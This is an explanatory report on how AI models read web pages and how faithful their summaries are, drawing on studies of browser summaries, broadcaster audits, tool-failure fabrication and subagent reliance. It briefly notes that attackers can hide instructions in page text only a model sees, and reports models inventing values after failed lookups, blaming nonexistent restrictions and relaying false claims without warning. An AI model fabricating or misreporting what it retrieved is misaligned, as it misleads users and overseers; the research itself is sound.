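An extractor sorts the HTML into elements such as headings, paragraphs and table cells, often leaves out the menus, and writes out the rest, including hidden text, in the order it appears in the code. Style rules can hide a paragraph by making it transparent, shrinking it to nothing or moving it off the screen. A browser applies these rules, but most extractors discard them, so their output doesn't show which text was hidden. Agent Ecosystem Testing found no styling in what Anthropic's API tool returned. In Saxton's tests, every extractor kept white text on a white background and text meant only for screen readers.

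The text a model receives can differ from what a person sees on the page, usually without anyone intending harm. On the backup service's pricing page, the switch between monthly and yearly billing may work by hiding one of two prices that are both in the code. A person sees $15, or $12 after flipping the switch. The model receives both prices side by side, with no indication of which applies to which billing period. An attacker can use the same difference to place instructions where only a model will read them.

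To leave out hidden text, the software has to render the page as a browser would and work out how each element finally appears. Chen, Chen and Karray did this for their comparisons. But strict filtering also removes useful text, such as the collapsed answers in an FAQ, which may well include a company's cancellation terms, so labeling hidden text as hidden seems better than deleting it.

Extraction can also break up the rows of a table. One converter that Saxton tried turned a PDF into text with names and scores on separate lines. Tables on web pages are more likely to keep their rows if they use HTML table elements, because an extractor can convert those to Markdown. Many pricing pages instead arrange separate boxes to look like a table, and the extractor may then list all the plan names before all the prices.

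A screenshot avoids most of these problems. It leaves out text that a person can't see, keeps prices under the right plans, and shows a crossed-out price as crossed out. But it captures only what was on the screen, so it misses folded sections, the addresses behind links, and anything further down unless the software scrolls. Small type, such as the footnotes on a pricing page, is the hardest for the model to read. Claude Code shrinks large images before passing them to the model, and Anthropic suggests cropping to the relevant area if the model misses fine detail.

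Another option is to open the page in a browser and extract the visible text. The browser runs the page's scripts, and the extraction can leave out hidden text, but this method is slow and can still scramble a table. For a single important price, an assistant could reasonably use both the extracted text and a screenshot, and tell the user if the two differ.

### When a failed fetch passes for an answer

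In 2023, ChatGPT summarised a nonexistent article about Taylor Swift and science education for Willison, and GPT-4 also produced a summary when given the same address. ChatGPT described an article about a tweet Swift had sent, while GPT-4 described an opinion piece Swift had written. Only someone who saw both summaries would have noticed a problem.

Assistants can now open web pages, but problems arise when the software gives the model other text as if it were the page. WebFetch could once pass a service's error message to the model as page text. Claude Code's search results had the same fault, and Anthropic has fixed both.

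How often does a model then make something up? Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash look up facts such as an account balance in simulated company systems, and made every lookup fail. They counted an answer as dishonest if it stated a value the tool hadn't supplied or blamed a restriction that didn't exist. When the tool reported an error, the model gave no dishonest answers at all under the researchers' standard instructions. When the tool reported success but the value was missing or unusable, the rate depended on what came back in its place:

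| What the tool returned | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| A clearly reported error or timeout | 0% |
| A reply cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| An empty result | 8.1% |
| Out-of-date information | 18.6% |
| A garbled value | 23.3% |
| A blacked-out value | 45.3% |

The percentages won't carry over to web pages, since the systems were simulated and the model is no longer recent, but the pattern probably will. The model answered honestly when the software reported the failure, and unreliably when it had to infer the failure itself. A model also has to infer the failure when a web page arrives empty with a success code.

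To fix this, the researchers added one sentence requiring the model to state, before answering, whether the retrieval had worked. Dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. Few developers seem to have made this change, since none of the nine agent toolkits that Sethi and colleagues examined included instructions for the model on what to do when a tool fails.

A model can also make the opposite mistake by reading an error page and concluding that the real page doesn't support a claim. Zhang had a model check whether web pages still supported statements that had cited them in 2023. When every response with a success code was counted as a page, 21.9% of the sources that could be checked appeared to no longer support the statements. The figure fell to 5.8% after unusable responses were removed.

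### What an assistant should report with every answer

An answer should indicate whether the assistant got the page, when, and how much of it. Zhang recommends that fetching tools return the type of outcome (content, bot check, empty frame and so on) instead of just a success code. Anthropic's API already supplies the time of retrieval, but Chen, Canini and colleagues report that none of the services they tested shows it to the person asking. Counting characters before and after any cut shows how much of the page the assistant received.

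For the pricing page, the report could be a single line under the answer: "Read example.com/pricing, copy from 14:05 today, all 9,200 characters, scripts not run." The software should write this line from its own records, since models have proved unreliable at reporting what they received.

If the fetch failed, the line should include the stage that failed, because the remedy depends on it. If a blocklist or robots.txt stopped the fetch, the user can open the page and paste in the text. If the page came back empty, it should be loaded in a real browser, and if the copy was old, the page should be fetched again. If the assistant still offers a price from its training data, it should say that the price came from there.

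## How faithful the answers are to the page

A model can misreport a page even when it receives the full text. Most of the good evidence comes from news, because researchers can collect thousands of articles and compare each one with its summary. In the largest such study, the articles didn't fully support about one in six summary sentences. Published error rates for assistants that handle news range from 2.5% to 81%, and much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers counted.

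### How researchers measure faithfulness

The usual method has two steps. A grader, which may be a person or another language model, splits the answer into statements. The grader then compares each statement with the source and gives it one of three labels. "Supported" means the source backs everything in the statement, "contradicted" means the source conflicts with some part of it, and "unverifiable" means the source neither confirms nor rules out some part of it. The score is

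support rate = supported statements ÷ all statements

Suppose an assistant describes the backup service like this: "The Pro plan costs $12 per user per month. It includes unlimited storage. You can cancel at any time." The page lists the $12 price and a 2 TB storage limit but doesn't mention cancelling. The first sentence is supported, the second contradicted and the third unverifiable, so the support rate is one third.

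The amount of text graded as one statement affects the score. If the assistant had joined the first two sentences with "and", the grader would have marked the whole sentence as contradicted, even though the price was correct, and the support rate would have been zero. Some researchers split sentences into single facts for this reason.

The method doesn't detect omissions. The answer "The Pro plan costs $12 per user per month" scores 100%, even if a footnote raises the price to $15 after the first year. An assistant can therefore improve its score by leaving out anything complicated, and a narrow question from the main model also raises the score.

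The method also doesn't detect errors in the source, so an assistant scores better by repeating a page's mistake than by correcting it. In a study by Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, an article gave a chapter title as the title of a book by Anthony Fauci, the former US health official. The summary gave the book's real title, and that sentence counted as contradicted.

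Emphasis can change too, even if the page supports every sentence of the summary. In the same study, an article first reported that a fire was under control and then described how it had started. The summaries put how the fire started first, which made the story more frightening.

### Summaries from three browsers

Xia and colleagues tested the summary features of Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Comet, the browser from the AI search company Perplexity. They took 1,000 political articles published between January 2024 and June 2025 from each of 15 US news outlets, five left-leaning, five centrist and five right-leaning. In February and March 2026 they used software to open each article in each browser, request the standard summary and save it. They removed very short articles, pages with only video or audio, and articles for which any browser failed to return a valid summary, which left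 13,777 articles and 41,331 summaries. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 split the summaries into sentences and labelled each sentence.

| Browser | Supported | Contradicted | Unverifiable | Summaries with every sentence supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 88.3% | 1.8% | 9.9% | 25.3% |
| Comet | 83.4% | 2.4% | 14.3% | 42.1% |
| Chrome | 76.6% | 3.3% | 20.1% | 12.1% |
| Average | 82.8% | 2.5% | 14.7% | 26.5% |

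At the average rates, a ten-sentence summary contains about 1.7 sentences (10 × 0.172) that the article doesn't fully support, including 0.25 that contradict it, or one contradiction for every four summaries. Edge's summaries would have 1.2 sentences without full support, and Chrome's would have 2.3.

Comet produced more flawless summaries than any other browser, even though a larger share of Edge's sentences were supported. Length could explain this, because a longer summary has more sentences that could be wrong. If errors fell at random, an eleven-sentence summary at Edge's rate would be flawless about 25% of the time, and a five-sentence summary at Comet's rate about 40%. But when Xia and colleagues held the browser and other factors constant, longer summaries had a higher share of supported sentences. That makes sense if many errors come from fitting too much information into too few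 words.

An outlet's political leaning made no significant difference to accuracy. Support ranged from 79.0% for Fox News to 87.0% for the libertarian magazine Reason. By topic, it ranged from 80.7% for articles about guns to 85.7% for articles about courts.

These figures cover only pages that loaded. Chrome sometimes returned a plausible summary when the screen showed a bot check instead of the article. The researchers discarded 628 such summaries from Chrome, about 4% of those that had looked valid, compared with seven each from Edge and Comet. Someone using a browser would at least see the bot check beside the summary. The researchers also dropped two outlets, Breitbart and ZeroHedge, because the browsers consistently declined to summarise them.

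### What was wrong with the unsupported sentences

A human annotator read 880 sentences from 90 of the summaries and found 163 that the article didn't fully support. This table combines the contradicted and unverifiable ones:

| Problem | Sentences | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Statement credited to the wrong person or group | 51 | One rights advocate predicted about 200 immigration agents; the summary credited the number to advocates and local officials |
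| Overclaiming | 37 | The article only implied that books were removed for reasons other than academic merit; the summary stated it |
| Inaccurate wording | 27 | Trump "has made few attempts" to reconcile with a rival became no attempts |
| Accurate background from outside the article | 19 | The summary identified two stock indexes as Indian, which they are |
| Text from elsewhere on the page | 19 | The summary named a city that appeared only in the title of an embedded video |
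| Made-up claim | 9 | The summary gave "security concerns" as Trump's reason for withholding a date; the article gave no reason |
| Correction of the article's own mistake | 1 | The title of Fauci's book |

Misattribution was the most common problem overall, and it accounted for 11 of the 19 outright contradictions. It often happens when a model merges statements by two people to save space, and the summary attributes both statements to both people. On a pricing page, the same merging could lead a model to list the Pro plan's support hours under the Basic plan.

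Xia and colleagues regard most of these errors as minor, but misattribution is fairly serious in news. A forecast of 200 agents carries more weight coming from local officials than from one campaigner, so a reader can't judge the number without knowing who gave it.

However, 39 of the 163 sentences did no harm. Nineteen added accurate background, one corrected a mistake, and 19 used text from elsewhere on the page, so they were faithful to the page but not to the article. The other 124 sentences, 14% of the sample, misreported something. A ten-sentence summary would have about 1.4 of these, which is probably a better estimate of the risk than 1.7.

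The nine made-up claims came from nine different summaries, so 10% of the summaries contained one. The sample covered only 30 articles, so the true rate could easily be 5% or nearly 20%.

### Does this deserve the phrase "broadly accurate"?

The paper's title calls the browsers "broadly accurate". Few sentences contradicted the article, and only about 1% were made up. Many of the other errors were wording mistakes that didn't change the main story. Someone who wants to know what an article is about, or whether to read it, will usually get a good answer.

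But nearly three quarters of the summaries had at least one sentence without full support, and nothing in the summary shows which one. The average also ignores omissions and gives every sentence equal weight, so a sentence that merely names the topic, which is easy to get right, counts as much as the one with the casualty figure.

Xia and colleagues also didn't ask journalists to summarise the same articles, so it isn't clear whether a careful person would score 85% or 99% under the same strict rule.

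"Broadly accurate" therefore describes the gist fairly, but it is too generous for anyone who needs a particular sentence to be right, such as a student quoting a politician. Nearly one in four sentences in Chrome's summaries is not fully supported.

### Summaries that are calmer than the article

The summaries also changed the tone of the news. Xia and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate the political slant and anger of every article and summary. Of the articles that expressed anger, 56.1% had calmer summaries, while 2.3% of the others had summaries that added anger. Of the slanted articles, 30.8% had less slanted summaries, and 94.7% of the neutral articles had neutral summaries.

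These ratings are less reliable than the accuracy labels. On a sample of 25 articles and their summaries, GPT-5.2 matched a human annotator 80% of the time on both slant and anger. Errors at that rate create some apparent change by themselves, because an article wrongly rated as slanted will often have a summary correctly rated as neutral. The overall totals are a safer guide:

| | Rated politically neutral | Rated free of anger |
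|---|---|---|
| Original articles | 60.8% | 40.5% |
| Comet summaries | 62.7% | 59.4% |
| Chrome summaries | 67.9% | 66.7% |
| Edge summaries | 74.8% | 79.8% |

All three browsers clearly removed anger. Edge also removed a good deal of slant, but Comet removed very little.

The browsers treated the two parties differently. They toned down 41.2% of the articles that favoured Republicans but only 22.6% of those that criticised them. For Democrats the figures were nearly equal, at 34.9% and 33.3%. After reading 20 of the articles closely, the researchers suggested that the difference comes partly from the articles themselves. Summaries easily drop the framing and selective quotation that praise often consists of, but they have to keep criticism when it is the substance of the article, as it often is. Criticism of Democrats also tended to be a side theme in articles praising Republicans, and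 summaries drop side themes first.

This explanation doesn't fully account for Edge. It softened 53% of right-leaning articles and 34% of left-leaning ones, while Chrome and Comet treated the two sides about equally. Edge usually introduces its summaries as "clear" and "concise", but it replaced "concise" with "neutral" for 6.6% of articles favourable to Republicans and 1.9% of those favourable to Democrats. Xia and colleagues conclude that Edge may really be biased towards softening pro-Republican content.

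The calmer tone could be a benefit, since angry and partisan news makes people more hostile to the other side and drives some readers away from news altogether. The summaries were also clearer, and they dropped the clickbait from most of the articles that used it. Readers who want the facts without the anger may well prefer them.

The opposite view is that a calm summary of an angry article misreports it. Tone shows how urgent the writer thinks a matter is and which side the writer is on, and readers need to know both to decide how far to trust the article. Someone who reads a neutral summary may think a partisan outlet is balanced.

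The two views can be reconciled because a summary can describe an article's slant without copying it. For one article, Comet wrote that the author argues it is misleading to blame Trump for something, while Edge wrote that the article discusses whether Trump is responsible. Both use calm language, but only Comet makes it clear that the author took a side. A sentence-by-sentence check could easily mark both as supported, which may explain how Edge could have the highest support rate and also change the articles' politics the most.

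### Why the broadcasters' audits found more errors

Two earlier audits found much worse results. In February 2025 the BBC reported that its journalists had found significant problems in 51% of the answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, then ran a larger audit with the BBC. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of the same four assistants in May and June 2025, and 271 journalists reviewed the answers. Of 2,709 answers to the shared questions, 45% had at least one significant problem. Among the answers the BBC graded, the share with significant problems fell from 51% in the first audit to 37% in the second.

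There seems to be no 2026 edition. The EBU was still citing the 2025 results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

A browser summary could also make some of these errors. Perplexity changed a union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" and kept the quotation marks. There were significant problems with the quotations in 12% of the answers that contained direct quotations. ChatGPT reported that a French politician lacked experience, but the source had said he lacked preparation. Copilot presented a politician's praise of NATO as fact.

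Most of the gap, though, comes from differences in the task and the grading. Sourcing was the biggest problem in the EBU audit, affecting 31% of answers. Assistants cited pages that didn't contain the claim, or gave no link. A browser summarising the open page has only one source, which the user can already see. Counting only accuracy, 20% of the audited answers had a significant problem.

The audit's instructions may also have made sourcing worse, as the EBU itself suggests. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Gemini often credited claims to that broadcaster without linking to it, and 72% of its answers had significant sourcing problems, compared with 15% to 24% for the other assistants.

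The assistants also had to find their own sources, which is much of the difficulty. For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC stories published the same day. Four of the six answered more than 90% correctly. Over 70% of all errors came from finding the wrong source or none, and models that found the right source almost always got the answer from it. This is encouraging for anyone who pastes in a link, since they have already chosen the source.

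Models answer less accurately when users misremember a detail. When Suzgun and colleagues put small false details into the questions, models that had scored 88% to 96% fell to between 19% and 70%. Multiple choice also raises scores, which were 16% to 17% lower on average in a smaller test without answer options.

The EBU's journalists judged answers against the facts on the day as well as against the page. Copilot told a BBC tester that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, using a BBC article from 2006 as its source. The journalists rightly counted that answer as wrong, though it could have passed a check that only compared it with the article.

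Finally, the choice of unit can turn the same set of answers into a success or a scandal:

| What counts as an error | Study | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence that contradicts the article | Xia and colleagues | 2.5% of sentences |
| A sentence without full support | Xia and colleagues | 17.2% of sentences |
| At least one sentence without full support | Xia and colleagues | 73.5% of summaries |
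| A significant problem with accuracy | EBU | 20% of answers |
| A significant problem of any kind | EBU | 45% of answers |
| Any problem, however small | EBU | 81% of answers |

The finding by Xia and colleagues revises the pessimistic picture from the audits, as they write, but only in part. The shares of answers with any flaw in the two studies are 73.5% and 81%, which is not a large difference for such different tasks. The newer study is better evidence about reading a given page, and the older one is better evidence about asking an open question. The assistants have also changed since both studies.

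The EBU's members also had an interest in the results, because they were judging products that compete with them for readers, and one member, CBC/Radio-Canada, is suing OpenAI over copyright. The audit dealt with this reasonably well. The journalists didn't know which assistant had written an answer, and a second team checked every significant problem they reported.

### Scientific and medical findings

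Overclaiming is especially risky with research, because a scientific finding usually applies only to the people and conditions in the study. Suppose a paper reports that a drug lowered blood sugar over 12 weeks in 120 adults with type 2 diabetes. The summary "The drug lowers blood sugar in people with diabetes" overgeneralises, because it also covers children, people with type 1 diabetes and years of treatment. Every word in the summary has a basis in the paper, so the error is easy to miss.

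Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, tested three models on the records of 200 completed clinical trials in cancer, mental health and diabetes. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote summaries for doctors, patients and insurers. Their instructions were to use only the trial record and to acknowledge missing data instead of filling it in. One annotator scored 51 of the summaries on six criteria, from 1 for a clear violation to 3 for full faithfulness. Avoiding unsupported claims had the lowest average, 1.55. Factual accuracy, which covered numerical results, was next lowest at 2.29, and the handling of statistical claims averaged 2.73.

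The test shows that a model can go beyond the source even when told to use nothing else, but 51 examples and a single annotator are too few to establish how often this happens. Williams also gave the models related research papers as background, but the share of sentences that an automatic checker counted as supported rose by only 1.3 percentage points.

Other medical evidence looks much better. Williams cites a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences of clinical summaries and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. They classed 44% of those as major, meaning they could affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment. That comes to about 84 sentences with major hallucinations, or one in every 155. That rate would be excellent for a news summary but is still a concern in a hospital that produces thousands of summaries a day.

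Fewer studies compare models with human experts. *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026) does, and it provides some of the baseline that the browser study lacks. Ten specialists each wrote a short review of the research on one clinical question, and software built on three models (Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1) answered the same questions from the abstracts of published papers. The specialists then scored the reviews without knowing who had written them, each skipping the question they had answered.

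The experts' reviews averaged 9.14 out of 10 for correctness, Sonnet's 9.12, Llama's 8.56 and GPT-4o's 8.16. Sonnet lost the fewest points for made-up content, and the experts lost the fewest for misinterpreting a paper. The specialists still preferred the human review in 26 of 50 comparisons, compared with about 12 expected by chance. They praised features that a support rate doesn't measure, such as drug doses, well-chosen references and clinical judgement.

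The study was small, and stronger models have since replaced the ones it tested. But it suggests that expert summaries also have flaws, and that by 2026 misreadings and omissions were a bigger problem in the better models than fabrication. Lozano and colleagues name misinterpretation, missing concepts and missing references as the main obstacles.

### How far to trust the graders

All of these figures depend on a person or model judging whether a sentence is supported, and people often disagree. In the browser study, two annotators labelled the same 269 sentences and agreed on 87% of them. They settled their differences, and one of them labelled the rest of the 880 sentences. GPT-5.5's labels matched the human labels 94% of the time.

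The model's agreement with the human annotator is less impressive than it sounds, because a grader that approved every sentence would have matched about 81% of the annotator's labels. The model disagreed with the annotator on about 53 sentences, a third as many as the 163 the annotator had flagged as unsupported. Its errors in the two directions seem to have roughly cancelled out, since the annotator flagged 18.5% of the sample and the model flagged 17.2% of the full set. The average support rate is therefore fairly reliable, even though any single label may be wrong.

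The counts of flawless summaries are less reliable, because a single false alarm makes a flawless summary count as flawed. If the grader wrongly flagged 3% of good sentences, a flawless ten-sentence summary would fail 26% of the time (1 − 0.97¹⁰). Errors that the grader misses can make a flawed summary count as flawless.

Human labels can be too lenient. Many test datasets label each summary as either faithful or unfaithful, and a single unsupported sentence is supposed to make the whole summary unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether people apply this rule. A three-sentence summary with one error scores 0 under the rule, but the average score of its sentences is 0.67. People often call such a summary faithful, as if they were judging by the average.

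The researchers had five language models label every sentence in four existing collections of summaries. They combined each summary's labels by the strict rule and by the average, then compared both results with the human labels. The average matched the human labels better for all five models in two collections, and for three of the five in the other two.

Errors by the models doing the grading may explain these results. Such errors affect the strict rule more, because a single false alarm changes the result, and the models disagreed with a human check on 10% to 29% of sentences. However, Zhang and colleagues calculated how many errors their method could tolerate, and all five models made fewer than that.

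Depending on the collection, between 2% and 40% of the summaries that people had called faithful contained a sentence that all five models rejected. An annotator reviewed 78 of these sentences and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful. This direct evidence is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the statistical argument.

The same leniency may have affected the EBU audit, where journalists rated each answer as a whole on each criterion. The second team checked the significant problems the journalists had reported, which would have removed false alarms but not found problems the journalists had missed.

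Developers often rank automatic answer checkers by how well they agree with human labels. If an answer with one wrong sentence can still be labelled faithful, the ranking favours checkers that also accept such answers. Labelling each sentence separately reduces the problem but takes much more work, and it can still miss errors. Zhang and colleagues found unsupported claims inside sentences that people had marked as faithful.

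## Checking an answer without reading the whole page

Most people never open the page an AI answer is based on, so they can't catch errors by comparing the two. Some checks are much faster than reading the page, but each misses certain kinds of error.

### How often people open the source

For Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), 900 US adults let researchers log every web page they visited in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a summary that Google puts above the search results with links to its sources. People clicked one of those links in 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to results pages without a summary.

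Searches that produce a summary are longer and more often phrased as questions, and a question with a short answer may not need a click. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the same data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, and the difference in clicks remained after they allowed for the wording of the search and each person's habits. This wasn't an experiment, so it doesn't prove that the summaries caused people to click less. The researchers also repeated the searches in April to see which ones produced a summary, so some people may have seen a different page in March.

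Asking about a particular page differs a little from doing a Google search. Someone who pastes a link into a chat window could open it with one click, but probably pasted it to avoid reading the page.

People report checking much more often than the logs suggest. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 42% of people who get news from chatbots said they always or often click through to the original source, according to Press Gazette. The figure was 56% in South Korea and 26% in Denmark. The Decoder gives the result as 4% of everyone surveyed, which implies that about one person in ten uses chatbots for news. Reeves's *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (2026) reports a UK survey for a publishers' trade body in which one in four ChatGPT users said they click links. People tend to overstate good habits, so the logs are better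 evidence of behaviour, but they cover a different product.

Even people asked to judge an answer seldom look at its sources. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to assess the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, without mentioning the references. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, but the students hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked about 12%. Average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. The study was tiny, and students might have felt able to judge some of the answers from memory, such as why leaves change colour in autumn.

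### What readers notice and what they learn

Readers can't judge from an answer's style when to be careful. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) showed research abstracts to 69 people with a background in machine learning, most of them with doctorates. The participants couldn't reliably tell which abstracts a model had written or edited, but they were confident in their guesses. They rated human-written abstracts that a model had edited highest for clarity and trustworthiness. The study measured trust, not the ability to spot errors. Its model was also small and old, so text from a current one would presumably be even harder to recognise.

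The evidence on learning is mixed. In *ReLay* (2026), 50 people understood more from an AI summary they could ask questions about than from a longer summary written by a person, but neither was compared with the full source. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), a review, cites a study by Etkin and colleagues in which skilled readers understood a text less accurately from an AI summary than from the original, possibly because the summary left out details they needed.

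Relying on an assistant may also affect how well people read without one. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes an experiment in which 104 people had GPT-5 in a sidebar for five reading-comprehension problems and then did three more without it, while 97 others worked alone throughout. The paper treats the result as further support for the claim in its title.

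### Highlighting the evidence on the page

Software can show the evidence to people who won't look for it. In *PageGuide*, Nguyen, Bui and colleagues (2026) built a Chrome extension that numbers the elements of a page and has the model attach an element number and an exact phrase to every claim. When the user clicks a claim, the page scrolls to that phrase and a box appears around it.

In a laboratory test, 92 students each checked eight answers, four with the highlights on and four with them off. Some of the answers were wrong. Half the tasks involved finding information on one crowded page, such as a transit timetable or a map, where the student had to verify two pieces of evidence. The other half involved following an assistant through several steps, such as finding a photo on one site and adding the clothes in it to a shopping cart on another.

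| | Accuracy without highlights | Accuracy with highlights | Time without | Time with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 65% | 77% | 73 s | 67 s |
| Finding information on a page | 53% | 62% | 77 s | 75 s |
| Following several steps | 76% | 88% | 80 s | 74 s |
| Answer was correct | 71% | 86% | 82 s | 71 s |
| Answer was wrong | 60% | 70% | 76 s | 77 s |

The overall gain in accuracy was statistically significant. But people did worst on tasks that involved finding information on a page, which is mostly what a page-reading assistant does. Without highlights they scored 53% on these tasks, barely better than guessing if they only had to choose between right and wrong. Highlights raised that score by nine points, but this gain is less certain than the overall one. Each condition had about 184 answers, and by a rough calculation that treats them as independent, chance alone would produce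 a gap that large about one time in twelve.

The overall times of 73 and 67 seconds are odd because they are lower than the times for both kinds of task, and an ordinary average can't be lower than all its parts. The results for each kind of task suggest a drop from about 79 to about 74 seconds. Either way, highlights save around five seconds, so accuracy is the better reason to use them.

Highlights helped people confirm correct answers more than they helped them catch wrong ones. Students still misjudged three in ten wrong answers when the evidence was marked. 89% of them agreed that PageGuide made answers easier to verify when finding information, though their accuracy on that task was 62%.

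The highlights can also be wrong, and a wrong highlight looks as convincing as a right one. When Nguyen and colleagues ran a model on the page-finding tasks, it answered 70% of them correctly, but 30% of the evidence it identified was wrong, and it missed 40% of what it should have found. These pages were deliberately hard, so results should be better on an ordinary article.

### Four checks in order of effort

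The easiest check is to ask for the exact sentence behind each claim, preferably in the original question. If a separate reader model handled the page, the main model usually no longer has the text, so if it is asked for quotations later, it has to fetch the page again or may invent them. A claim that comes back without a supporting sentence is immediately suspect.

Quotation marks don't guarantee that the words are on the page, as the EBU's audit showed. The second check is therefore to have a program search for each quotation in the text the model received, rather than the live page. The program should first make spacing, dashes and quotation marks uniform in the quotation and the text, since extraction often changes them. The search takes almost no time and doesn't need another model.

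The program can make the search more useful by rejecting very short quotations, such as "$12", which may occur in several places on a pricing page. It can also require every number in a claim, except calculated totals, to appear in the quotation.

A user without such a program can search the page for the quotation in the browser. If the search finds nothing, the model may have invented the words, or it may have received a different version of the page or text that the browser doesn't display.

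The third check uses citations that record positions in the text. In the API that Anthropic's *Citations* describes, software splits a document into sentences, the model indicates which ones support a claim, and the software copies those sentences from the document. In one example, the document reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." An answer that the sky is blue comes with a pointer to characters 20 to 36 and the sentence found there.

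Since the software copies the quotation, the model can't misquote it. In Anthropic's own tests, the feature also chose supporting passages better than a model that was simply told to quote. Anthropic guarantees that every pointer leads to a real place in the documents supplied, but not that every claim gets a citation. Instructions to return only structured data can suppress almost all citations. For PDFs, the pointer gives only a page number, and scanned pages without extractable text can't be cited at all.

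A cited passage can be on the page and still fail to support the claim. In Anthropic's documentation for its fetch tool, a sample answer states that an article's main argument is that AI "will transform healthcare". The cited sentence describes AI as "poised to revolutionize healthcare delivery". The citation points to real text, but one sentence can't show what an article's main argument is, and "poised to" is weaker than "will".

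The last check is to open the page at the passage and read the heading above it, the sentences on either side, and any footnote attached to it. Many browsers support links that jump to a given phrase, so an assistant can offer one beside each claim. It needs to build the link from the quoted words, because the recorded positions refer to the extracted text and not to the page on the screen.

### What a quotation check catches and misses

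Suppose the text extracted from the backup service's page includes these lines:

> Pro. $12 per user per month.* 2 TB of storage.
>
> Business. $20 per user per month.* 5 TB of storage. Support replies within an hour.
>
> New customers pay no setup fee.
>
> *First year only. Pro costs $15 and Business $25 after that.

The line about the setup fee comes from an expired offer, which the company hid instead of deleting. The assistant makes four claims about the Pro plan and gives a quotation for each:

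| Claim | Quotation | Found in the text? | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| It includes 10 TB of storage | "10 TB of storage" | No | The model invented the figure |
| Support replies within an hour | "Support replies within an hour" | Yes | The sentence is about the Business plan |
| It costs $12 per user per month | "$12 per user per month" | Yes | The answer omits the rise to $15 |
| There is no setup fee | "New customers pay no setup fee" | Yes | Visitors can't see this sentence, and the offer has ended |

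The program catches only the first. If the model had written 5 TB instead of 10 TB, the quotation would also have passed, because the page lists 5 TB for the other plan.

A reader who opens the page can find the other three fairly quickly. The hour is listed under the Business heading, the price has an asterisk, and the quoted sentence about the setup fee isn't there. A program could catch the false quotation by comparing it with the text that a browser displays. The omission is harder to catch because the page supports every statement in the answer. Here the asterisk signals the missing condition, but many conditions have no such mark. This is another reason to ask about conditions in the original question.

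The browser study by Xia and colleagues gives some idea of how often each check would help. Of the 124 sentences that misreported the article, only nine (7%) were made-up claims, the errors that a program searching for the quotation is most likely to catch. Most of the other 115 probably had a real sentence behind them, so the program would have found the quotation. A person who compared that sentence with the claim could have noticed many of these errors. The program is mainly useful for confirming that the sentence the person reads is actually in the article.

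A second model can also judge whether each quotation supports its claim, which makes sense when an assistant produces hundreds of answers a day. The second model will make mistakes too, as the grader in the browser study did.

### When another model receives the answer

In a design with a separate reader model, the answer goes first to the main model. Ideally, the main model would detect errors before passing the answer on, but it usually can't see the page either.

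In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested what models do with a wrong report. They asked 14 models to summarise documents from a set of 45: 15 well-known research papers, 15 papers published after the models' training data ended, and 15 nineteenth-century novels. The models could send each document to a subagent, which returned a five-sentence summary without the source text. The researchers had replaced one main claim in each summary with a false one. For example, the altered summary of the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, said the transformer used convolution (an older technique) instead of attention.

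On average, the false claim appeared in the final answer in 40.1% of cases, ranging from 22.5% to 61.4% depending on the model. The rate was 24.0% for the well-known papers, 40.8% for the novels and 55.4% for the new papers. The rate for new papers is the most relevant to web pages, because a model has seldom been trained on the contents of a particular price list or yesterday's news story.

The models didn't necessarily detect the false claim in the remaining cases, because a summary of a summary also leaves out true claims. In the six models also used for later tests, true main claims from unaltered summaries reached the final answer 68.1% of the time, compared with 39.0% for the false claims. The models therefore filtered out some false claims, but less than half as many as the 40.1% figure might suggest.

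A separate test removed the option of leaving the claim out. Seven models answered 60 multiple-choice questions about long documents, using a report of eight to ten sentences in which the researchers had altered the sentence that determined the answer. In 94.7% of cases, the models chose the answer that the false sentence supported.

Relying on the reader model is reasonable up to a point, since the same models answered 99.2% of the questions correctly with correct reports and 40.3% without a report. A model that routinely ignored its reader's reports would do much worse. But this reliance means that a reader model's wrong answer will nearly always reach the user if the question depends on it. If the reader model is wrong once in 20 answers and the main model passes on 94.7% of the errors, the user gets a wrong answer 4.7% of the time instead of 5%.

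The user may not get a warning either. Yang and colleagues ran similar tests with altered search results and program output. Only 4.2% of the answers that adopted the false information included a warning, and most of those warnings came from one model. In the test with program output, two models' reasoning mentioned a conflict about nine times in ten, yet the models still reported the wrong number.

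### Whether instructions to verify help

Yang and colleagues tried three extra instructions on six of the models. "Compare" told the model to compare the report with what it already knew. "Verify" told it to send a differently worded follow-up request if something conflicted with its knowledge. "Disclose" told it to report any conflict to the user.

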